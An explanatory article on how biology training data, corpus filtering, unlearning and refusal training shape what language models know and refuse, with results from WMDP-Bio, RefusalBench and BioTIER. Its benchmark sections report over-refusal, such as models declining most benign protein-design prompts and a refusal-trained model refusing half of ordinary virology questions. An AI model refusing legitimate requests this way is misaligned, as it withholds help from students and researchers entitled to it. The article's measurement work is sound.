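# How the choice of biology training data changes what language models know and refuse

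## Where domain data enters a model's training

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and later from sample questions and answers. Nearly everything the model knows about a subject comes from that text, so the people who assemble it have a good deal of control over what the finished model can answer.

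Biology gets particular attention because its textbooks and research papers can make a model a better tutor or laboratory assistant, but a small part of the same literature could help someone trying to cause harm. Some developers add a domain corpus (a body of text from one field) to make a model more expert, while others remove documents to make it safer. Developers also train models to refuse certain questions, and that training interacts with the choice of text in ways that are easy to misread.

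### From raw text to a chat model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers count that text in tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family built at the Allen Institute for AI. Those models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of more than 9 trillion. Even a developer with no interest in biology has to choose which text to include.

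*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two ways of choosing training data. *Selection* works on single documents. The developer keeps a subset S of the corpus, draws each document in it with probability 1/|S|, and never draws the rest. *Reweighting* works on groups. The developer sorts the corpus into domains and gives each domain k a share αₖ of the training, with the shares adding up to one, so that every document in a domain of size |Dₖ| has the same probability, αₖ/|Dₖ|. The difference matters for biology because halving virology's share halves the model's exposure to every virology paper, including vaccine trials as well as worrying papers. Developers need selection to remove a single paper while keeping the others in its domain.

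Developers judge individual documents with either hand-written rules or a trained classifier. A rule might discard any page that contains a word from a banned list, or any page whose average word length falls outside three to ten letters. Rules take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that they capture only surface features of a document. A classifier learns from labelled examples to score a property such as educational value or toxicity. Classifiers can also depend on surface features. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed one widely used classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

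The Olmo 3 team used both approaches at scale. They sorted web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then trained many tiny models on different mixtures to see which did best. The mixture they chose gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web. One of the topics is "Science, Math, and Technology", which is so broad that changing its share gives little control over virology in particular. The team also cut their collection of academic PDFs from 238 million documents to 108 million by removing duplicates, failed text extractions, personal information and junk. Removing data is therefore already routine, and screening for hazardous biology adds one more criterion to a long list.

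Annealing is the last part of pretraining, when developers give more weight to high-quality and specialist text. Many papers call it midtraining, though usage is loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase, more specialised than general pretraining and larger than the fine-tuning that follows. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes its value partly to timing, because noisy text brings diminishing returns late in training. The amounts are modest. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model aimed at mathematics and search, the developers sampled about 600 billion tokens from a pool of 2.86 trillion, and raised the share of what they class as knowledge data from 10.5% to 14.23% during the stage.

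Even a modest amount of annealing data can change a model's performance. Olmo 3's annealing stage used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and the smaller of the two models improved from 62.3 to 66.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Some of that gain may come from practice with exam-style questions, since the mixture contained a good deal of question-and-answer text. But a specialist document that would have little effect during pretraining can have a much larger one during annealing, so a developer who wants to keep a topic out has to check the data for both stages.

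In continued pretraining, a finished model is trained further on next-word prediction, using a domain corpus. Whoever chooses the data has to balance material from the new field against the risk that the model loses knowledge or abilities it already has. Lee, Han and Yun (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026) therefore mixed 5,000 biology documents with 10,000 general ones from Wikipedia.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions paired with the answers it should give. These datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, and Xu and colleagues report that training on a small, well-chosen subset can match or beat training on the full set. The right choice of examples depends on the model, because examples from a field it already knows well may add little.

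Refusal training is fine-tuning in which some of the example responses decline the request. Choosing the data means deciding which requests the model should refuse and which it should answer. WildJailbreak, a public set of over 262,000 request-and-response pairs, includes both harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised forms. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), the plain harmless requests are meant to limit over-refusal, the tendency to refuse legitimate requests that are safe to answer.

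A chat model normally learns to refuse near the end of training. Continuing to pretrain it on biology text after that reverses the usual order, because the biology text comes after the refusal examples and includes none unless someone adds them.

### Not knowing and not answering

A model may fail to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it has been trained to refuse. Pretraining and annealing supply most of its knowledge, while refusal training mostly changes which questions it answers. Knowledge and refusals can change separately. For example, the later of two releases of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model had additional reward-based training. Its score on a set of safety tests was 83.6, up from 68.8, while its MMLU score was 86.4, up from 85.4. This is only rough evidence because the safety score measures more than refusals, but the model's behaviour clearly changed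 much more than its knowledge.

An example of a harmless immunology question is which cells control infection with Epstein–Barr virus, the usual cause of glandular fever. The answer is natural killer cells and several kinds of T cell.

Suppose a model wrongly answers a biology question by saying that red blood cells absorb the virus. The likely cause is that the correct fact was missing or rare in the training text, or that later training damaged the model's ability to recall it. The reply can still be fluent and confident, since pretraining taught the model to continue text whether or not it has learned the fact.

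A model that replies that it does not know which cells are responsible may have the same gap in its knowledge as one that guesses wrong. But somewhere in its training, admitting ignorance became more likely than guessing. More immunology text might well fix both failures.

Adding more biology text to the training data would probably not help a model that replies, "I can't help with questions about viruses." The model may already know the answer, but it refuses because the question resembles requests it was trained to refuse. The remedy is better refusal data that includes harmless questions about viruses with proper answers.

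Some evidence suggests that these differences extend beyond wording to models' internal activity. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared chat models' internal activity on requests that call for refusal on safety grounds, exceed the model's abilities, or are too vague to answer. In the model they mapped most closely, activity on the safety requests was more similar within that group than to activity on the other requests. The samples were small (at least 32 requests of each kind), so the boundaries between groups are less certain than the broad pattern.

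Lee and colleagues show what happens when an evaluator ignores the distinction. They made several altered versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open chat model. They gave one version refusal training, with 500 refusal examples mixed into about 7,000 ordinary ones, and used RMU, a form of unlearning, on another. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. They then tested the versions on ordinary virology questions and on questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of proxy knowledge about biological threats. Proxy knowledge is publishable knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge and stands in for it. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model graded them.

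| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio: correct | WMDP-Bio: refused | WMDP-Bio: wrong | Ordinary virology: correct | Ordinary virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Refusal-trained | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Unlearned (RMU) | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

The refusal-trained model and the unlearned model get similar numbers of WMDP-Bio questions right, but the first refuses nearly all of them, while the second refuses almost none and answers incorrectly. On ordinary virology questions, the refusal-trained model refuses almost half, and the unlearned model answers them all, though less accurately than before unlearning. These figures come from a single run of each model, but gaps of 90 points are unlikely to be noise.

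### Dual-use knowledge and its neighbours

Virology does badly in that table because it is close to the knowledge being targeted. Lee and colleagues call knowledge dual-use if it serves legitimate science but could also help someone cause harm. They stress that in such fields, hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Adjacent biology, such as ordinary virology, is the benign knowledge closest to the hazardous part, so an imprecise intervention damages it first.

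The Epstein–Barr fact above comes from a passage that Lee and colleagues print as an illustration. They scored sentences automatically by comparing their wording with a list of terms about manipulating organisms and a list of clinical terms, then marked those above a threshold as hazardous. Only one sentence in the passage crossed the threshold, a list of the immune cells that control the virus. That sentence could appear in an undergraduate textbook and should not have been marked. The clinical sentences on either side, about defects in immune cells, stayed below the threshold. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a heuristic with room for improvement.

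Researchers usually draw such lines with two collections of text. The forget set contains material a model should not learn or should unlearn, and the retain set contains material it should still learn. Unlearning methods train on both to weaken the model's knowledge of the first and preserve its knowledge of the second. Data filtering, which removes chosen documents or words from a corpus before training, can use a forget set as a sample of unwanted text. The biology forget set that accompanies WMDP-Bio contains 24,453 documents and includes plenty of harmless science, such as the Epstein–Barr passage.

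The retain set deserves as much scrutiny. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned with one made up of general conversation, common-sense questions and school-level science. None of it targeted university virology, so the refusal-trained model had few examples of where to stop refusing.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as adjacent. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on corpora with hazardous biology removed. They measured benign biology knowledge with high-school and college questions, and left out virology because it overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. Lee and colleagues chose virology as their adjacent subject because it was so close. An intervention could therefore look harmless by the first measure and damaging by the second.

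### Open and closed weights

How a model is released determines what its developer can protect and how. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model and train it further. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and has users send requests to its servers, so it can screen those requests, check the replies, and treat some customers differently from others. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dual-use material out of the model and let trusted users consult that material through a separate database.

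An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Users don't have to go through the developer's server, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing techniques for making models resist tampering fail after at most a few hundred steps of further training. They also cite work from 2023 which found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. If that is right, refusals give little protection once the weights are public, and it makes more sense to ask whether the model ever learned the material. Lee and colleagues, whose method keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model, state that they assume closed weights.

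### A tutor and a corpus

A university group that wants a biology tutor for its undergraduates might start with an open chat model, textbooks, lecture notes and a modest computing budget. Someone else has already pretrained the model, so the group can only continue pretraining or fine-tune it. The group wants the model to give more correct answers and to answer the Epstein–Barr question, while still refusing the few requests that should be refused. It therefore has to find out whether training on a few thousand pages of harmless textbook material will change refusal behavior that someone else trained into the model.

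A developer must decide which biology papers to leave out of a new model's corpus before there is a model to test, and its choice affects everyone who later uses the model, including the university group. Filtering the corpus is one of the few controls available to a developer that plans to publish the weights. A developer that plans to keep them private can include more papers and restrict access to the model instead.

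Mistakes in choosing pretraining data are expensive to reverse. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole project, including fine-tuning, cost $2.75 million at market prices. They can test a possible addition with much less compute by training briefly on five billion tokens of the candidate text mixed with five billion of web text, then comparing the result with training on ten billion tokens of web text alone. This shows what a set of papers adds to a model already trained on most of the web. To learn the effect of leaving the papers out, a developer has to train a separate model without them.

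## Measuring what a model knows and what it refuses

The university group needs to measure its model's knowledge of biology and find out which questions the model refuses before training it on textbooks. After training, the group should ask the same questions again with the same instructions and settings, and sort every reply as correct, wrong or refused. A developer who filters a corpus compares the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way. Fine-tuning runs on identical data can produce different results, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence.

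### A test built from proxies

Researchers usually measure hazardous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published it in *The WMDP Benchmark* alongside similar tests for cybersecurity and chemistry, and spent more than $200,000 on the three. They began with threat models, which describe how a language model might help someone work towards a biological attack. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that such a person might run into, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

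A public test of dangerous facts would reveal those facts to anyone who downloaded it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous material, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, reviewers also left questions they judged especially hazardous out of the public set. Some of the remaining questions cover ordinary science, such as which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any student of gene therapy would learn.

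According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score holds only if the proxies are correlated with the hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety reports some support for this, finding that unlearning the public material also removed knowledge that the withheld questions tested. That result comes from one unlearning method in 2024, and a developer could still get a low score by removing only the tested facts.

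### Right answers without the question

A model can score above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a question about what the influenza virus's RNA polymerase does, for example, the correct option is longer and more specific than the three wrong ones, probably because question writers add detail to a right answer until nobody can dispute it.

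Three language models scored between 50.1% and 54.7% when given the options without the questions. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, at least for the highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, because its training data reportedly stops three months before the test came out.

For their first repaired version, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. Three models guessing at random would all have been right on only about 20. The remaining 868 questions are harder to guess, but not impossible. Llama's 54.7% corresponds to about 696 correct answers, so removing the 405 leaves it with 291 of the 868, or 34%, without seeing the questions. The other two models have 29% and 27%. A score in the low thirties on this version may therefore reflect skill at guessing.

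The second repaired version hides the options. The team removed 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with an "all of the above" answer, and kept 1,076. The evaluator runs the model once for each candidate answer and works out how probable the model finds that answer as a continuation of the question:

score(a) = (1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the n tokens of answer *a*. Dividing by n keeps short answers from having an advantage, since each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Random guessing still gives 25% accuracy, but the model can no longer compare the options.

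The two versions can give different impressions of the same model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 34% on the 868 questions and close to chance with the options hidden. Guessing would explain the difference, but the hidden-option format is also harder and may miss weak or partial knowledge that a model could use to recognise the right answer. Both tests take little compute, so evaluators can run them together.

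Exam practice is another possible confounder. A filter that removes biology documents might also remove some exam questions, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened for hazardous biology. Both models' scores rose by about two percentage points, and the gap between them remained. Conversely, if the university group's textbooks have quizzes at the end of each chapter, some of the tutor's improvement may come from practice with quizzes.

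### Which biology the model should keep

Evaluators usually use parts of the MMLU exam to check whether a model has lost knowledge it was meant to keep. Lee and colleagues use its virology questions to test adjacent knowledge, its biology questions to test general biology, and its non-science subjects to test more distant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues exclude virology and medical genetics, and report one score for high-school and college biology and another for the 53 subjects outside biology.

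A fall in the virology score may partly reflect the loss of knowledge that the developer meant to remove, but leaving virology out would hide accidental damage. An evaluator can instead report virology separately from the other biology subjects. Small changes in the score need caution because the virology set has only 166 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

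Averages can hide the damage, since a 30-point fall in virology would lower the average over all 57 MMLU subjects by only about half a point. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, compares WMDP-Bio accuracy with an MMLU average that concentrates on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. That is better than an average over all subjects, but it still cannot show which subject suffered.

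### Correcting for chance

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Comparing raw scores therefore makes a loss of knowledge look smaller than it is. The chance-corrected score subtracts the guesses from both sides:

R = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of c. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c)/(1 − c). R, the share of the original knowledge that remains, is k after the change divided by k before the change. The (1 − c) cancels in this ratio.

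Guessing alone would score about 25% on a four-option test, so that share should be subtracted before scores are compared. If a hypothetical model scores 65% before a change in training data and 45% afterwards, it has kept (45 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 50%, of what it knew. Without the correction, the figure would be 45/65, or 69%. On the 868-question test, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 43.2%, and the model trained with the milder of their two filters scored 33.9%. The filtered model therefore kept 49% of the unfiltered model's knowledge, compared with 78% if guessing is ignored.

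A model that doesn't know the answer can still beat chance by ruling out one bad option or picking the longest one, and the formula counts both as knowledge. The formula also becomes unstable when the first score is close to chance. A model whose score falls from 28% to 27% appears to lose a third of its knowledge, although a few lucky guesses could account for the whole change.

Refusals also distort the calculation. In Lee and colleagues' work, the original Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio with the options shown, and the refusal-trained version scored 1.9%. This gives an R of −0.43, which makes no sense as a share of knowledge. The score fell far below chance because the model declined questions that it could have got right a quarter of the time by guessing. A score well below 25% is therefore a reason to read the replies before drawing conclusions about knowledge. An evaluator can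 also compare the probabilities that the model gives the four option letters, without letting it write a reply. This shows more of what the model knows but does not measure its refusals.

Written answers need no correction for guessing, since a model is unlikely to produce the right fact by luck. They are also much harder. The same Qwen model's score falls from 79.2% to 42.7% when it writes its own answers. Scores from the two formats should never be compared with each other.

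### RefusalBench and its matched prompts

To measure refusals, an evaluator needs some requests that a model should decline and others it should answer. If the two groups differ in length, style or type of task, the evaluator can't tell what the model is reacting to. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with prompts written in sets of three. The prompts in each set pose nearly the same protein-design task, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, but the target differs.

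The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline target comes from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use target either is a toxin or comes from an organism that needs the highest level of containment or that the United States regulates as a "select agent". The 47 sets contain 141 prompts in total. The team checked that the three tiers had similar prompt lengths and that no technical term appeared in only one tier.

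Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026, running every prompt five times on each model. Three judge models classified each reply as full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-response, and each reply received the majority label. The strict refusal rate, which counts both direct and indirect refusals, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

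The team also wrote 15 control prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse, because they ask for harmful procedures with no defensive or medical purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Three others refused once in 75 attempts. The control helps interpret a low refusal rate on the main test, because a model that fails the control may rarely refuse anything.

Weidener and colleagues ranked the models by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign prompts. It measures how well a model's refusals distinguish the two kinds of prompt, rather than how often the model refuses. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0.

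| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Refused overall | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

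Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate, but it is close to useless by J because it refuses almost everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J. The overall refusal rate rose by 16 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and all of the increase came from benign and borderline prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. A developer who tracked only the overall rate might mistake this increase for a safety improvement.

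J depends on what the evaluator counts as hazardous. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be the start of an antidote, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when the 15 control prompts replace the dual-use prompts as the hazardous group. The model refuses flagrant requests and gives partial help with most of the dual-use ones.

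### BioTIER and its three risk sets

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that sorts prompts by who should get an answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The highest-risk set has 249 prompts that models should refuse to answer for anyone. Another 149 cover dual-use research that models should refuse to discuss with the public but could discuss with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are safe to answer, and many of these deliberately touch on virology, biosafety or bioweapons at a harmless level.

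Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. On the two sets that call for refusal, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest rate. A single ranking would hide either its high refusal rate on hazardous prompts or its low answer rate on harmless ones, so the team plots the two rates against each other.

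SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that most of the wrongly refused prompts lay close to the boundary of risk, and treats these refusals as errors of judgement rather than a blanket refusal of biology. That is a fair reading of the data, but such errors could still often affect virology students, because nearly all of their questions fall near that boundary.

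Overall scores also hide differences between topics. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. The same theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the mistakes that the four most cautious models made on the refusal sets. Those models could score around 95% overall while getting most of the prompts on one topic wrong.

The two benchmarks sometimes give different results for the same model. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless ones. The type of request may explain this, since RefusalBench's prompts request detailed protein-design protocols, while BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly shorter and more conceptual. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything in RefusalBench but less than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. This difference is harder to explain, though access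 route or settings could be responsible.

A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Neither benchmark contains the kind of questions undergraduates ask a tutor, so the university group will need its own set, with harmless questions about viruses and immunity like the one on Epstein–Barr virus.

Both teams also tested whole services, which may include filters outside the model. Marshall and colleagues first tested four models in May 2026 and retested them in July. The share of hazardous prompts refused rose 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell 15 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from the provider's interface, whereas none had in May. Researchers studying the effect of training data should test the model's weights directly, without outside filters.

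The instruction that opens a conversation can outweigh the effect of training on refusal. When Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative instructions on five models with a sample of 36 prompts, refusal rates for the three models from outside Anthropic changed by 27 to 87 percentage points.

Neither benchmark measures harm. BioTIER records whether a reply contains the requested information, but does not test whether that information is accurate or usable. Marshall and colleagues cite a laboratory trial in which novices with access to mid-2025 models did not do significantly better overall than novices without access.

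### Keywords and model judges

Searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with" is the least computationally demanding way to detect refusals. Weidener and colleagues used a program of this kind for their 15 control prompts. It searches the first 600 characters of each reply for strong refusal phrases, and counts empty or blocked replies as refusals. It always classifies the same reply the same way.

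They also compared the keyword program with their three judge models on 150 prompts, split evenly across the three tiers. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of the prompts. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that only the judges detected. The program never labeled an answer as a refusal, so its refusal counts should be slightly low.

That agreement may not carry over to a model after domain training. Commercial models often refuse in a few standard phrases, which a keyword search can easily find. A model just trained on thousands of pages of textbook prose may refuse in more varied wording, or drift into general remarks about the immune system without answering. The keyword program would then count fewer refusals even though only the style had changed. It could also count "I can't say which cells are responsible" as a refusal on safety grounds.

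Model judges can handle such replies if they are told what to count. Marshall and colleagues first check whether the provider's system reports a blocked reply. If not, three small models vote on whether the reply contains the specific content the user asked for. A partial answer with warnings counts as an answer, and generic information in place of an answer counts as a refusal. All three judges agreed on about 96% of replies. The judges come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models were also tested, so they may favour their own companies' models, though asking whether the content is present leaves less room for this than asking about quality. Weidener and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing judges from companies with no model in the original line-up.

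Small differences in the definition of refusal can change the results more than the choice of judge does. GPT-5.4 Mini directly refused 27.2% of dual-use prompts, indirectly refused 14.9% and gave no usable response to 3.8%. Its refusal rate is 42.1% if direct and indirect refusals count, but 31.0% if direct refusals and non-responses count. Weidener and colleagues use both definitions in different parts of their paper. An evaluator should choose one definition before the first test and have a person read a sample of the replies, including some that the judges agreed on.

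### Selectivity and the balance of safety and utility

Lee and colleagues define two summary measures that suit before-and-after comparisons. Refusal selectivity shows how far a model confines its refusals to hazardous questions:

selectivity = 1 − (benign refusal rate / hazardous refusal rate)

It is 1 when the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 when it refuses benign ones just as often.

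The other measure starts from correct answers. Safety is the share of the original model's hazardous accuracy that has gone, and utility is the share of its accuracy on adjacent biology that remains:

safety = 1 − (hazardous accuracy after / hazardous accuracy before)

utility = adjacent accuracy after / adjacent accuracy before

Lee and colleagues combine safety and utility with a harmonic mean, 2 × safety × utility / (safety + utility). A model that refuses everything has a safety of 1 and a utility of 0, so its harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

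Two hypothetical models start from the same original model but receive different refusal training. An evaluator asks each to write its own answers to 100 hazardous and 100 adjacent questions.

| | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions refused | 0 | 76 | 50 |
| Adjacent questions refused | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Overall refusal rate | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Hazardous questions answered correctly | 50 | 12 | 25 |
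| Adjacent questions answered correctly | 50 | 48 | 35 |
| Refusal selectivity | – | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Safety | – | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Utility | – | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | – | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Models A and B each refuse 80 of the 200 questions. Selectivity is 1 − 4/76, or 0.95, for Model A and 1 − 30/50, or 0.40, for Model B. Model A's safety is 1 − 12/50 = 0.76 and its utility is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.76 × 0.96 / 1.72, or 0.85. Model B's harmonic mean, calculated the same way, is 0.58. The models have the same refusal rate even though Model B refuses 30 harmless questions and correctly answers twice as many hazardous ones as Model A.

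Selectivity should be reported alongside the hazardous refusal rate, because a model that hardly ever refuses can still get a perfect score. In the RefusalBench results, Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.4% of dual-use prompts and no benign ones, which gives it a selectivity of 1.

The harmonic mean has a different weakness in multiple-choice tests, because Lee and colleagues do not correct it for chance. Their original model scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio. If an unlearning method erased everything the test covers, the model would guess and score 25%, so safety would reach only 1 − 25/79.2, or 0.68. Even with no loss in virology, the harmonic mean could not exceed 0.81. Lee and colleagues report 0.83 for their own method, which trains the model to refuse and so can push its score below chance. A model that refuses can therefore get a higher harmonic mean than one that does not know the answers. Using 1 −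 R for safety, capped at 1, and R for utility would remove most of that advantage, as would a test with written answers.

Even with written answers, the harmonic mean cannot distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues' refusal-trained and unlearned models scored almost the same in the written test, 0.760 and 0.759, despite their opposite refusal rates. Yet the unlearned model's replies were less safe. At least one of three judge models found practical detail, such as procedures or quantities, in 13.8% of its replies to hazardous questions, compared with 3.5% for the refusal-trained model.

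## What textbooks and research papers add to a chat model's biology

After measuring its chat model, the university group has to turn textbooks into training data. It can train on the text as it is (continued pretraining) or convert it into questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning. For TextbookReasoning, a well-documented example of the second approach, Fan, Wang and Liu extracted 651,840 questions from about 12,800 university textbooks (*MegaScience*, 2025).

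### From a shelf of books to a question set

Fan and colleagues collected PDFs from the web, dropped books whose metadata restricted public access, and had a language model sort the rest by subject and level. They then removed everything below university level. Of the books that remained, 2,305 covered biology and medicine, and 6,057 covered computer science.

The team cut the books into chunks of 4,096 tokens and had Llama 3.3 70B search each chunk twice. The stricter search accepted only questions that need several steps of reasoning and have a full solution in the book. The looser one accepted any complete question with an answer, and let the model turn plain statements into questions. "Which cells control infection with Epstein–Barr virus?" would pass only the looser search, because answering it takes only recall. In biology, the stricter search produced 1,394 question-answer pairs and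 the looser one 102,926, so keeping only reasoning problems would leave very little data.

Textbook exercises often make poor training examples as printed, because the question may refer to a figure on another page and the answer may be a single word. The team therefore used DeepSeek-V3, another open model, to rewrite each question-answer pair using the source passage, adding missing context and explanation. They then used Llama to flag pairs that still referred to outside material or contradicted themselves, and deleted those pairs.

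When Fan and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the trained model's average over 14 tests fell from 58.33% to 13.15%. The model had probably learned to write clipped or malformed answers that the scoring program could not read. Missing knowledge can't explain a fall that large, because on the tests in medicine, chemistry, computing and physics, most of them multiple-choice, the model averaged 20.37%, which is probably worse than random guessing. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, so the university group should have a lecturer compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the book.

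The team next removed questions that matched benchmark items. For each question in the set, it retrieved the five most similar items from 13 benchmarks and used Llama to check whether any was a paraphrase. This step removed 17,252 biology questions, almost a quarter of those remaining, but only 4% of the mathematics questions. Biology courses and exams cover the same facts, while a mathematics problem can have endless variants. The benchmarks include MMLU but not WMDP-Bio, so the university group would have to add WMDP-Bio to this check if it wants to report a score on it.

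TextbookReasoning contains 52,850 biology questions, about 8% of its total, while mathematics makes up 65%. MegaScience combines TextbookReasoning with questions from two other public sets, NaturalReasoning and Nemotron-Science, for a total of 1.25 million. Three methods of reducing TextbookReasoning each lowered the average score by about two points, so MegaScience includes all of it.

### What the trained models gained

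Fan and colleagues took base models, which have been pretrained but have had no chat training, and fine-tuned each on MegaScience. They then compared each result with the developer's official chat version of the same base model. This comparison shows which of two fine-tuning sets works better, but gives little evidence of how much biology the textbooks added. The university group will instead start from the official chat version.

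Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.33% after training on textbooks alone (the TextbookReasoning dataset), below the official chat model's 58.80%. The MegaScience version averaged 61.01%. The paper reports no separate biology score, so the last column below averages the changes on the closest substitutes, three medical tests (MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA).

| Base model | Official chat version, 14 tests | MegaScience version, 14 tests | Change, in points | Change on the medical tests, in points |
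|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.18% | 41.19% | −2.99 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.50% | 51.35% | −0.15 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.80% | 61.01% | +2.21 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.76% | 50.71% | +0.95 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.25% | 62.64% | +0.39 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.82% | 67.87% | +2.05 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.70% | 71.52% | +2.82 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.62% | 73.86% | +3.24 | +2.6 |
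| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.67% | 51.07% | +1.40 | −4.1 |

Larger models generally gained more overall, though Qwen3-4B was an exception. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with such difficult material unless they train on something easier first. In the Qwen3 family, however, medical scores rose by 1.9 to 3.5 points at every size, and the smallest model gained the most. Much of the overall trend comes from mathematics and hard reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B lost 9.3 points and Qwen3-14B gained 1.5. A small model may therefore gain in biology even if its average score doesn't improve.

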